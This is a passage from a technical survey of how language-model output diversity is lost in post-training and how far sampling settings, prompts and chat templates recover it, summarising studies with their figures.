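With 64-token continuations, the shortfall was 6% to 11% after an 8-token opening and about 4% to 5% after a 32-token one, so it shrinks when the model has more context. Wu and Farnia also found it in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The shortfall generally grew as they added samples, so these percentages depend on the number of samples.

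So some narrowing seems to exist before post-training, despite the asymmetry of the loss. But it looks small next to the effect of post-training, which cut the average Vendi Score by nearly half in the Olmo 3 comparison described earlier. The two studies use the score differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

Other studies confirm that base models are more varied than their post-trained versions. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that base models capture the diversity of human speakers. On Reddit conversations, its base models wrote more varied continuations than the instruction-tuned versions by three different measures, but this doesn't rule out a shortfall from human variety as large as the one Wu and Farnia found. Scale alone doesn't seem to cause the narrowing, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*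 (2026) found that diversity falls with size in post-trained models but not in base models.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested Llama 3.1 on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model spread its answers much more evenly than four post-trained versions did. Meta's post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias. In a game of hide-and-seek against an opponent that always searched the most likely spot, a perfectly random player would win about 85% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, and Meta's post-trained version won 31.0%.

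These tests use a random number generator as the standard, which people don't meet either. People also favour 7, and they avoid repeats when they make up a random sequence. In sequences of ten numbers, the base model repeated itself about as often as chance would predict, while the post-trained models mostly avoided repeats. On this task the base model was probably more varied than people would be.

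### Long texts drift toward randomness

Over longer texts, base models have the opposite problem from the one Wu and Farnia found. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories or computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the per-token entropy of each model's own text with that model's average loss on the human text.

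That loss equals the entropy of human text plus the KL divergence, so it can't be lower than that entropy. If a model's entropy is above its loss, its output must be more random than human writing. Cao and colleagues found such a gap, and it grew as the text got longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported rising entropy in GPT-2 and in an older type of neural network.

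The likely cause is that errors accumulate. A model occasionally draws a rare token, which then becomes part of its input. That makes the context unlike most of the model's training data, so its next predictions are less certain and another rare token becomes more likely. Larger models had nearly the same problem with ordinary text, though they improved at code. According to the scaling trend that Cao and colleagues fitted, reducing the error tenfold for text would take about ten billion times as much data.

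This is consistent with the shortfall in short continuations, because Wu and Farnia's texts were at most 64 tokens long and had little room to drift. The two measures also differ. Entropy counts every unpredictable token, including nonsense, but a text can become incoherent without adding a new idea or subject. The usual remedy for incoherence is to make unlikely tokens rarer or exclude them at each draw. This keeps long texts coherent but removes some of the variety that pretraining preserved.

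## Sampling methods and prompts

The program that runs a model can exclude unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent, and it can flatten the probabilities to make answers more varied. With post-trained models, though, these settings recover little variety before the text turns to nonsense. Changing the prompt recovers more. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time will often produce many others if the prompt asks for a list.

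### From probabilities to text

The simplest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token:

$$y_t = \arg\max_i P(i \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, including the prompt. Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely text overall. Suppose the first token can be "the", with probability 0.6, or "a", with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.3 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding picks "the" and produces a text with probability 0.18, while the most likely text starting with "a" has probability 0.36.

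Beam search reduces such mistakes by carrying several partial texts forward. At each step it extends all of them and keeps a fixed number, those with the highest total log-probability:

$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Carrying two partial texts would be enough to find the better one in this example.

Both methods always give the same output for the same prompt. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that, for open-ended writing, searching for the most likely text produced bland output that often repeated one phrase over and over. People regularly choose words to which a model assigns a low probability, so the most likely text is not typical of human writing. Text from plain sampling tended instead to become incoherent, much like the long texts described in the previous section.

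Most of the usual settings are compromises between these two extremes. Temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. They become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at 2. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Raising $T$ increases variety, but it makes unlikely tokens more probable whether or not they fit the context.

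The other common settings are cutoffs. They rank the tokens by probability, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, keep the top of the list, and rescale the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. They differ in where they cut the list.

| Method | Tokens kept | Kept from 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | Kept from ten tokens at 0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with $k = 2$ | The first $k$ | 2 | 2 |
| Top-p, with $p = 0.9$ | The fewest for which $p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(n)} \ge p$ | 2 | 9 |
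| Min-p, with $m = 0.2$ | All with $p_{(i)} \ge m \, p_{(1)}$ | 2 | 10 |

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of the shape of the distribution, so it discards good options when many tokens are about equally likely. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, and min-p both keep more tokens when the distribution is flatter.

At a given temperature, a sampling cutoff can only remove possible tokens. If it adds variety at all, it does so by removing the worst tokens, which lets users raise the temperature further before the text becomes incoherent.

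### Good tokens mixed with bad ones

This works well only if the acceptable tokens are at the top of the list. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They added each token to an unfinished answer, let the model complete the text greedily, and labeled the token acceptable if another language model judged the completed text acceptable.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues moved the cutoff from the first token down to rank 80,000 in a story written with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The share of kept tokens that were acceptable dropped sharply near the top of the list. The share of acceptable tokens that were kept rose slowly and was still rising far down the list. Acceptable and unacceptable tokens were interleaved, so no cutoff could keep most of the acceptable ones and exclude most of the others. The researchers call this a failure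 of order calibration.

The losses also build up over a text. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, a cutoff strict enough to exclude bad tokens also discards 10% of the acceptable continuations. Only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the acceptable texts can then still appear. The general theorem concerns texts with at least $m$ such steps. If a cutoff method produces acceptable texts with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of acceptable texts it can still reach is at most

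$$(1-\delta)^{-C} e^{-cm}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $C$. This covers any rule that keeps the top of the ranked list, even one that chooses a new cutoff at every step. But it assumes that the program draws evenly from the tokens it keeps. Real samplers favour the likelier ones, so they can keep some bad tokens and rarely draw them.

That preference for likelier tokens causes a different problem, which the paper calls a failure of shape calibration. Even when the acceptable tokens rank first, a few of them usually get most of the probability. Suppose a text has ten points at which exactly two tokens are acceptable, so that there are 1,024 acceptable texts. At each point the model ranks those two first, and every token is a tenth as likely as the one above it (0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on). Changing the temperature then has the following effect, where the effective number is the exponential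 of the entropy.

| Temperature | Chance that the whole text is acceptable | Effective number of acceptable texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 35% | 248 |

No temperature makes the text both reliable and varied in this example. A second theorem generalises the result to any task in which the acceptable tokens rank first and the probabilities fall geometrically with rank. If the text must be acceptable with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the effective number of acceptable texts, as a fraction of all of them, is at most $e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$, where $m$ is now the number of points with more than one acceptable token. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, $c(\epsilon)$ approaches $\ln 2$, so each such point at least halves the fraction. This is because near-perfect reliability requires the probabilities to fall so steeply that only the first token at each point is likely,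 and at least one other acceptable token goes unused.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report these failures across 14 language models from several families, although some of their tests used only one model. Among the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models they compared, larger ones had a slightly better trade-off overall. But when at least 80% of the tokens the cutoff kept had to be acceptable, the share of acceptable continuations it recovered stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

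Two tests separate the problems. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, and a special cutoff always kept the right number of tokens without being told which ones were acceptable. Every answer was valid and coverage was perfectly even, so the token order was right for this task and the ordinary methods failed only because they stopped in the wrong place. In the second, on open-ended prompts, a filter used the acceptability labels for the first two tokens of each answer and then let generation continue normally. It raised the embedding diversity of the answers to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no filtering. These averages have a spread of 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the ordinary methods is uncertain.

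The labeling may accept too many tokens. A strange word counts as acceptable if the model writes a sensible text around it, so some of the "lost" options may be ones few writers would want. The measure of diversity also treats every acceptable answer as equally desirable, but people don't choose evenly among acceptable answers either.

### When one option has nearly all the probability

Temperature has little effect when the model assigns almost all the probability to one option. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time.

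The logits show why. If the second option's logit is lower than the first's by a gap of $\Delta$, its odds against the first option are

$$\frac{P_T(\text{second})}{P_T(\text{first})} = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

On the 70/30 task the gap was 14.75 nats. Rounding that down to 14 gives the second option odds of about 8 in 10 million at a temperature of 1 and about 9 in 10,000 at a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of $14/\ln(7/3)$, or about 16.5. At that setting, a token 30 nats below the top one, which would appear about once in 10 trillion draws at a temperature of 1, would be about a sixth as likely as the top token. A vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of such tokens, and together they would be far more likely than A and B combined.

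This was one of the larger gaps. With three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, the gap was 3.75, so the second option would be picked about 2 times for every 100 picks of the first at a temperature of 1, and about 15 times at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature helps somewhat in such cases, but reaching the requested ratio would still take a temperature of about 7.

GPT-4o did no better when asked to be random without a stated target. It answered 42 in 78% of calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

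Yet the same model could write out the distributions it failed to sample from. Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Averaged over five target distributions, the error was 0.52 when each draw came from a separate call, and 0.03 when a single call asked for either a list of 20 draws or the probabilities themselves. None of seven prompts meant to improve the separate calls brought the error below 0.43. One of these prompts gave the model an algorithm for turning a random number between 0 and 1 into an answer, but the numbers the model made up were not random either.

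These results make describing a distribution look easier than it is, because the prompt stated the target and the model could largely copy it. A test on opinion surveys is more informative because the model had no stated distribution to copy. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one in the role of 100 people with different demographic profiles. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from those of the real respondents. In a smaller set of calls repeated 50 times, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Asking the model once for the distribution of answers in the population reduced the distance to 0.22, which is still a sizeable error.

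Newer models differ widely. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls. On the 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 chose its more common answer 77% of the time, fairly close to the target. Although it was far off on some other tasks, the paper's title is too strong a claim about this model.

### The dispute over min-p

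Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p sampling in *Turning Up the Heat* to ease the trade-off between coherence and variety. They had people rate the quality and diversity of text from different samplers and reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings".

The claim became important in the debate over the Artificial Hivemind because Jiang and colleagues used min-p to test whether a sampler designed for diversity would make models' answers less alike. Even with min-p, 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that the remedy had to come from training.

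*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-analysed the human ratings and found that the original paper had left out the scores for ordinary temperature sampling, a third of the total. The original paper had also pooled all settings into a single statistical test. One setting used top-p with $p = 0.1$, which often leaves only the most likely token and so puts top-p at a disadvantage.

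Instead, they ran twelve tests on the settings meant to give high diversity, comparing min-p with two other samplers at three temperatures, for both quality and diversity. Five tests favoured min-p at the 5% level. After correction for multiple testing, only the result for quality against one sampler at a temperature of 3 remained significant, and none of the six diversity results did.

Min-p may still have a small advantage, since its average score was higher in all twelve comparisons and the correction is strict. But in the min-p researchers' second human evaluation, min-p led only in settings where its own text scored lower on both quality and diversity than in other settings. It may therefore limit the damage from a high temperature, but a user who wants good and varied text would do better with a lower temperature.

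Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also wrote the later critique of the Hivemind paper, in which they argue that the failure of a sampler with no proven benefit is weak evidence about other methods. The objection is fair, but experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that the Hivemind paper's conclusion may hold for cutoff methods in general, since min-p, top-p and top-k all had the same problem. Neither result is evidence about prompts, which the Hivemind study did not test.

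### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling is the best-known attempt to get more variety from the prompt alone. It comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, and works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for several responses, typically five, each with a numerical probability. It tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution of possible responses. A variant asks only for responses with probabilities below 0.10.
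2. The model writes all five responses, with their probabilities, in one output.
3. The program splits the output into separate responses, and repeats the call if it needs more than five.

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer is that post-training pushes a model toward the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. The most typical response to a request for one joke about coffee is a very common joke. A request for a distribution of jokes also has a most typical response, but that response contains several different jokes. (Why training favours typical responses is a question for a later section.)

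They tested this by asking for the names of US states. Ordinary requests for one state kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12).

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found gains when they generated 30 stories for each of 100 prompts. The average cosine distance between stories rose from 0.302 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.299 to 0.407 for Llama 3.1 8B. Quality scores from language model judges also rose.

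The method works, but the probabilities may contribute little to its effect. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a plain request to list all possible answers. The paper's measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the quality scores of all distinct answers, divided by the highest possible total. The table gives results for 50 answers to open-ended questions. The highest possible score for 50 answers is 25%, because the scale assumes 200.

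| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Request to list all answers, in the user's message | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Request for all responses, in the system prompt | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| The same, with probabilities (closest to the original method) | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities made no difference or made things worse in three of four comparisons, and helped very slightly in the fourth. On questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, results were mixed, and Llama did somewhat better with probabilities.

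This conflicts with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that verbalized sampling beat simple lists. Zhang and colleagues asked for a few responses at a time and measured distances between embeddings, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and counted distinct answers, weighted by quality. But Jang and colleagues also found that a list worked as well as stated probabilities. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing several answers in one output, where the model can take the earlier ones into account.

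Asking a model to list answers increases variety but lowers quality. For a typical model among the 18 that Liu and colleagues tested, asking 50 separate times for one answer gave about 14 distinct answers, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all the answers in a list gave about 28 distinct answers out of 50, but the average quality fell to 3.7. Quality declined as each list went on, and on one set of questions the listed answers were about a third as long as those from single requests. These drawbacks may not matter for brainstorming titles, but someone who wants one good short story might prefer to ask for a single story.

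### Rewording the request

A prompt that asks for a single answer can also be reworded. In the metaphor experiment described earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues compared "Write a metaphor about time", and the same request for eleven other topics, with five rewordings. One only added the word "creative". Others asked the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected domain, or to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The last told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach.

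All five rewordings raised the average effective rank, and the poet prompt raised it most.

| Measure, averaged over twelve topics | Original prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Participation ratio, all models pooled | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The change looks large in the first three rows. Longer answers don't explain it, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers. Both columns also have the same number of answers, so sample size isn't the cause.

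But the effective number of ideas, calculated from labels that a language model assigned to each answer, barely increased, and the increase was not statistically significant for any rewording. Effective rank can be high when answers share an idea and differ only in wording, as the river metaphors showed. A prompt that elicits stranger vocabulary could therefore add many dimensions without adding many ideas.

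Other results suggest a real change, though. The average distance between answers also rose, both within each model and in the pool. Under the most effective rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may have contained new ideas that the labels missed, and others may have been too obscure to contain a clear comparison, so human readers would have to judge them.

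The rewordings did not clearly move the models apart. The effective rank of the differences between models rose somewhat, but the average distance between the models' centres did not. Asking models for different stories had a similar result in the story experiment.

### Alternatives that models rarely give

A model that gives a narrow range of answers after post-training may still be able to produce the alternatives, as the rarer metaphors for time suggested. When asked for a single answer, it can put most of the probability on a few options, yet still produce others in a different context, such as the middle of a list.

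Part of this ability exists before post-training. When Jang and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for lists of 20 draws, the lists matched the targets fairly well, with errors from 0.01 to 0.17. The assistant's lists were slightly better on average, so post-training had not damaged the ability.

The wording of a request also seems to affect which answers a model gives. Jang and colleagues asked four small models five open-ended survey questions, such as one about the respondent's occupation. Using ten paraphrases of a question instead of one fixed wording raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01 nats. This suggests that different phrasings make different answers likely, so mixing phrasings produces more varied answers. Changing the language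 in which a model reasons appears to have a similar effect. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that combining samples from several reasoning languages makes the output more diverse.

Lists can become repetitive too. When Jang and colleagues requested the same list of 20 draws ten times, the items came in nearly the same order each time. The model had apparently constructed one representative list instead of making new random draws. Those tasks were artificial, but the open-ended questions show a milder version of the same problem. Liu and colleagues needed about seven lists to collect 50 answers from GPT-5.4, which gave about seven answers per list. Only 27 of the 50 were distinct, no better than the average for the 18 open models.

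Different models do best on different questions, so combining them can also increase diversity. On questions from real chatbot users, the best single model had a diversity coverage of 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have given 33.0%, and a small program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%. Like the lists and paraphrases, this works around the problem but leaves the probabilities behind each model's single answer as concentrated as before, so anyone who asks once in the usual way will still tend to get the most likely answer.

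## Where post-training narrows the output

Models lose most of their variety in post-training. The stage that removes it differs between models, and the training data may matter as much as the training method. Some of the loss is harmless because some of the answers that disappear are wrong.

### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. These were the base model and 12 models built from it along three lines. The three Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the three Instruct models answer directly. Both of these lines include one model from each stage of training, which were SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The developers made the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, maths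 and programs to stories and questions about contested values.

The table shows how each stage changed the average distance between answers to the same prompt, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

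The developers started Instruct's SFT stage from the Think model after its SFT, when that model had 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, and DPO then removed nearly all of the gain.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised the Instruct line's variety by 21 points and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37. SFT reduced the Think line's variety by 80 points on one set of news summaries, but by only 45 on IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check.

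The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but improved much less than the Instruct and Think models. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, while it preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning may have preserved variety here partly because it changed the base model so little.

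### Training data or training method

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods in the same order, yet lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where the loss occurs depends more on the make-up of the data than on the method. The Think line's SFT examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's SFT used about as many examples, but from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. A model that imitates two similar teachers should produce a narrow range of answers, so Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more teachers.

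This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data's breadth. The two SFT stages also had different starting points, and the Instruct data left out the written reasoning and included added examples of calling software functions. The DPO data differed too. DPO may have had little effect on the Think line because SFT had left little variety to remove. A cleaner test would train some copies of one base model on answers from a few teachers and other copies on answers from many, and keep everything else the same.

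Both lines also ended with about a third of the base model's variety. If broader data helped, it delayed the loss of variety without reducing it much.

The results come from one model family at one size, with a temperature of 0.6 throughout. The recommended temperature for the base model is higher, and raising it to that setting increased the model's average distance from 0.323 to 0.368. That difference is too small to explain losses of more than 60%.

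### The branching factor

Evidence from other model families comes from a different measure. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens that a model chooses among at each step. If $H$ is the total entropy of the model's outputs for a prompt, and $N$ is their length in tokens, the branching factor is

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

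Suppose a model chooses evenly between two tokens at half of the steps, and at the others one token has nearly all the probability. Its average entropy is about $0.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.35$ nats per token, so its branching factor is about 1.41.

Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 outputs per prompt, mainly for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. It was usually two to five times as high in the base models as in the post-trained versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where post-training could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2.

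Because post-training leaves so few likely tokens, changing the sampling settings has little effect. On multiple-choice science questions, the worst of four settings lowered the score of the post-trained Llama 3 70B by 3% and that of the base model by 19%. However, the difference in branching factor can be small. On the same kind of question at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the post-trained one.

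Even a low branching factor allows many possible texts. At 1.2 per token, a 100-token answer effectively has about 80 million versions. The branching factor doesn't measure how much these versions differ in meaning, so they could all make the same point in slightly different words.

The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer got longer, even in base models, so some narrowing within a text happens without post-training. Yang and colleagues probably didn't see the drift toward randomness found in long texts from base models because they used top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$, which excludes many of the rare tokens that start the drift. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued.

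Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly steers a model toward openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write answers, with a small post-trained model supplying a word whenever the base model was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped. This supports the idea, but part of the drop may come from the test's design, because the small model supplied words exactly where the base model had the most options.

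They also measured the branching factor after each stage on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO caused the larger drop, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In separate models from the RLHFlow project, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, and then to 2.17 with either DPO or a standard form of reinforcement learning. So SFT often causes the largest loss, but not always, even within one model family.

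In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel measured variety across prompts, taking one output for each of many prompts. Their results on preference training differed from those of an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, who had found that preference training greatly reduced variety compared with SFT. Guo and colleagues think the results differed probably because the tasks did.

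### Varied words, similar meanings

During post-training, the Olmo 3 models' answers became more alike in meaning, but not in wording. Karouzos and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in each set of answers and divided by the number expected for that amount of text. Averaged over the 15 tasks, this score rose from 0.42 for the base model to 0.58 for both the final Think and Instruct models. On stories, the Think line's score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

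Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that post-trained models express the same content in varied words. Some of the rise may instead come from the base model repeating its own phrases, a common fault at low temperatures. The base model scored higher on stories, 0.36, at its recommended settings. The score also didn't always rise. On GSM8K, for example, the Think line's score fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

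Answers with similar wording can also disagree. On questions about contested values, the average distance between the Think line's answers fell by 78%, yet a classifier still detected slightly more contradiction than agreement between them. The model may be expressing several points of view or may be inconsistent, and the classifier can't distinguish the two.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning narrows the output by leading a model to the same conclusion more often. They report that making the Think models answer without reasoning restored no variety, and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights. On the twelve tasks other than summarisation, the final model's average distance was 0.118 with or without reasoning.

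Summaries were an exception. On Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning doubled the average distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and the distance also rose on both sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. A judge preferred the Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% when the model reasoned first. Skipping the reasoning can therefore make answers more varied, but it rarely does, and quality drops sharply when it does.

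### Fewer wrong answers and fewer kinds of right ones

A model can lose variety by making fewer mistakes. If a base model gives five different answers to a maths problem and four are wrong, training that removes the wrong answers reduces variety but improves the model.

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the diversity lost through giving fewer wrong answers from the narrowing among correct ones. They measured the average distance between all answers, then between correct answers only. If the second falls nearly as much as the first, most of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike. They calculated that this accounted for 83.4% of the loss on IFEval and 57% to 64% on maths. On two sets of programming problems, it accounted for 38% (MBPP) and less than 10% (HumanEval).

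These shares depend on the method of calculation. On MBPP, the average distance fell from 0.291 for the base model to 0.089 for the final Think model, and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct answers. Dividing the second drop by the first gives 65% rather than 38%. The correct answers also come from different sets of problems for the two models, because a problem counts only if a model solved it at least twice, and the base model solved far fewer. The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is too large for such choices to remove, but the MBPP figure is uncertain.

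The narrowing among correct answers can reduce the accuracy gained by drawing many answers and keeping the most common one. With 16 answers, this method raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's score by only 0.4 points, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers were nearly identical.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combined variety and quality in a single score. They had Llama and Tülu models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, which specified the input but not what to do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors on every test input, and two valid programs count as the same if they always give the same outputs. The simplest version of the score is

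$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid programs}}{\text{number of programs generated}}$$

A model that produces 5 valid programs out of 32, all different, scores 0.16, while one that produces 24 valid programs, only 12 of them distinct, scores 0.38.

A language model rated the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts. The table compares models after preference training (DPO or reinforcement learning) with models after SFT only. The figures are differences in standard deviations, and a positive figure means more variety after preference training.

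| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Variety, adjusted for quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Distinct behaviour among valid programs only | −1.31 | – |

The sign changes because preference-trained models produce many more valid programs, which outweighs the repetition among them. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, where correct answers also became more alike. The preference-trained model is the better choice for getting as many usable programs as possible from a fixed number of attempts. But variety among good stories probably shrinks, and that is the relevant measure if the concern is that everyone will get the same story.

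The result for stories is less certain than the one for programs. The score multiplies the distance between each pair of stories by both stories' quality ratings, so it depends heavily on the judge's taste. If the judge gives unusual stories low ratings, they add less to the measured variety.

### Chat templates

Programs that run chat models wrap each request in a template that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Post-training uses the same markers throughout. Yun, An and colleagues (*The Price of Format*, 2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five post-trained models the same requests on nine tasks, with and without the template.

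Answers varied more without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, the average distance between completions of a short story was 0.192 with the template and 0.385 without it. In another test, 1,024 requests for a random news item produced mostly science headlines with the template, but a mix of sports, health, politics and other topics without it.

Removing only the special markers restored less variety than removing the whole template. Answers were still more alike when the plain words "user" and "assistant" surrounded the request than when the request appeared alone. With the full template, raising the temperature added less variety than it did without the template, and asking for creativity made little difference to stories.

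Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model with and without the template. The table gives the average distance over six tasks, along with accuracy on maths and on instructions with checkable constraints.

| Template in training | Template in use | Average distance | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.417 | 39% | 31% |
| Yes | No | 0.520 | 24% | 16% |
| No | No | 0.507 | 44% | 31% |

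Dropping the template after training made answers more varied but much less accurate. The model trained and used without a template gave nearly as varied answers and lost no accuracy. This suggests the accuracy loss comes from the mismatch between training and use, and developers could avoid templates without hurting performance on these tests. However, the experiment covers only SFT on one small model, so later training stages might still narrow the output of a model trained without templates.

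These results qualify the claim that the loss of variety is in the weights. Post-training seems to tie narrow behaviour partly to the chat format, so a request without the chat template can avoid some of it. But some of the variety that returns may be of poor quality, because Yun and colleagues did not filter the answers before measuring the distances between them. The template also affects comparisons between training stages. Yang and colleagues used templates only for the post-trained models, so their gap between base and post-trained models includes the template's effect.

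### Elias in the lighthouse

Post-training data can explain the general loss of variety more easily than it can explain which particular answers remain. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one familiar pattern to its source. They collected 20,000 stories by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for a story, with no further instructions. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words, 51.2% featured a lighthouse and 26.5% featured a character called Elias.

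They then looked for these words in published novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The table shows how often four of them occur per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

The words were also rare in the pretraining data. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, about 3,053 (3.9%) contained at least one of the eleven words. This figure overstates how common the pattern is, because a single ordinary word such as "baker" or "mayor" is enough for a story to count. Much of the rest was fan fiction or adult material.

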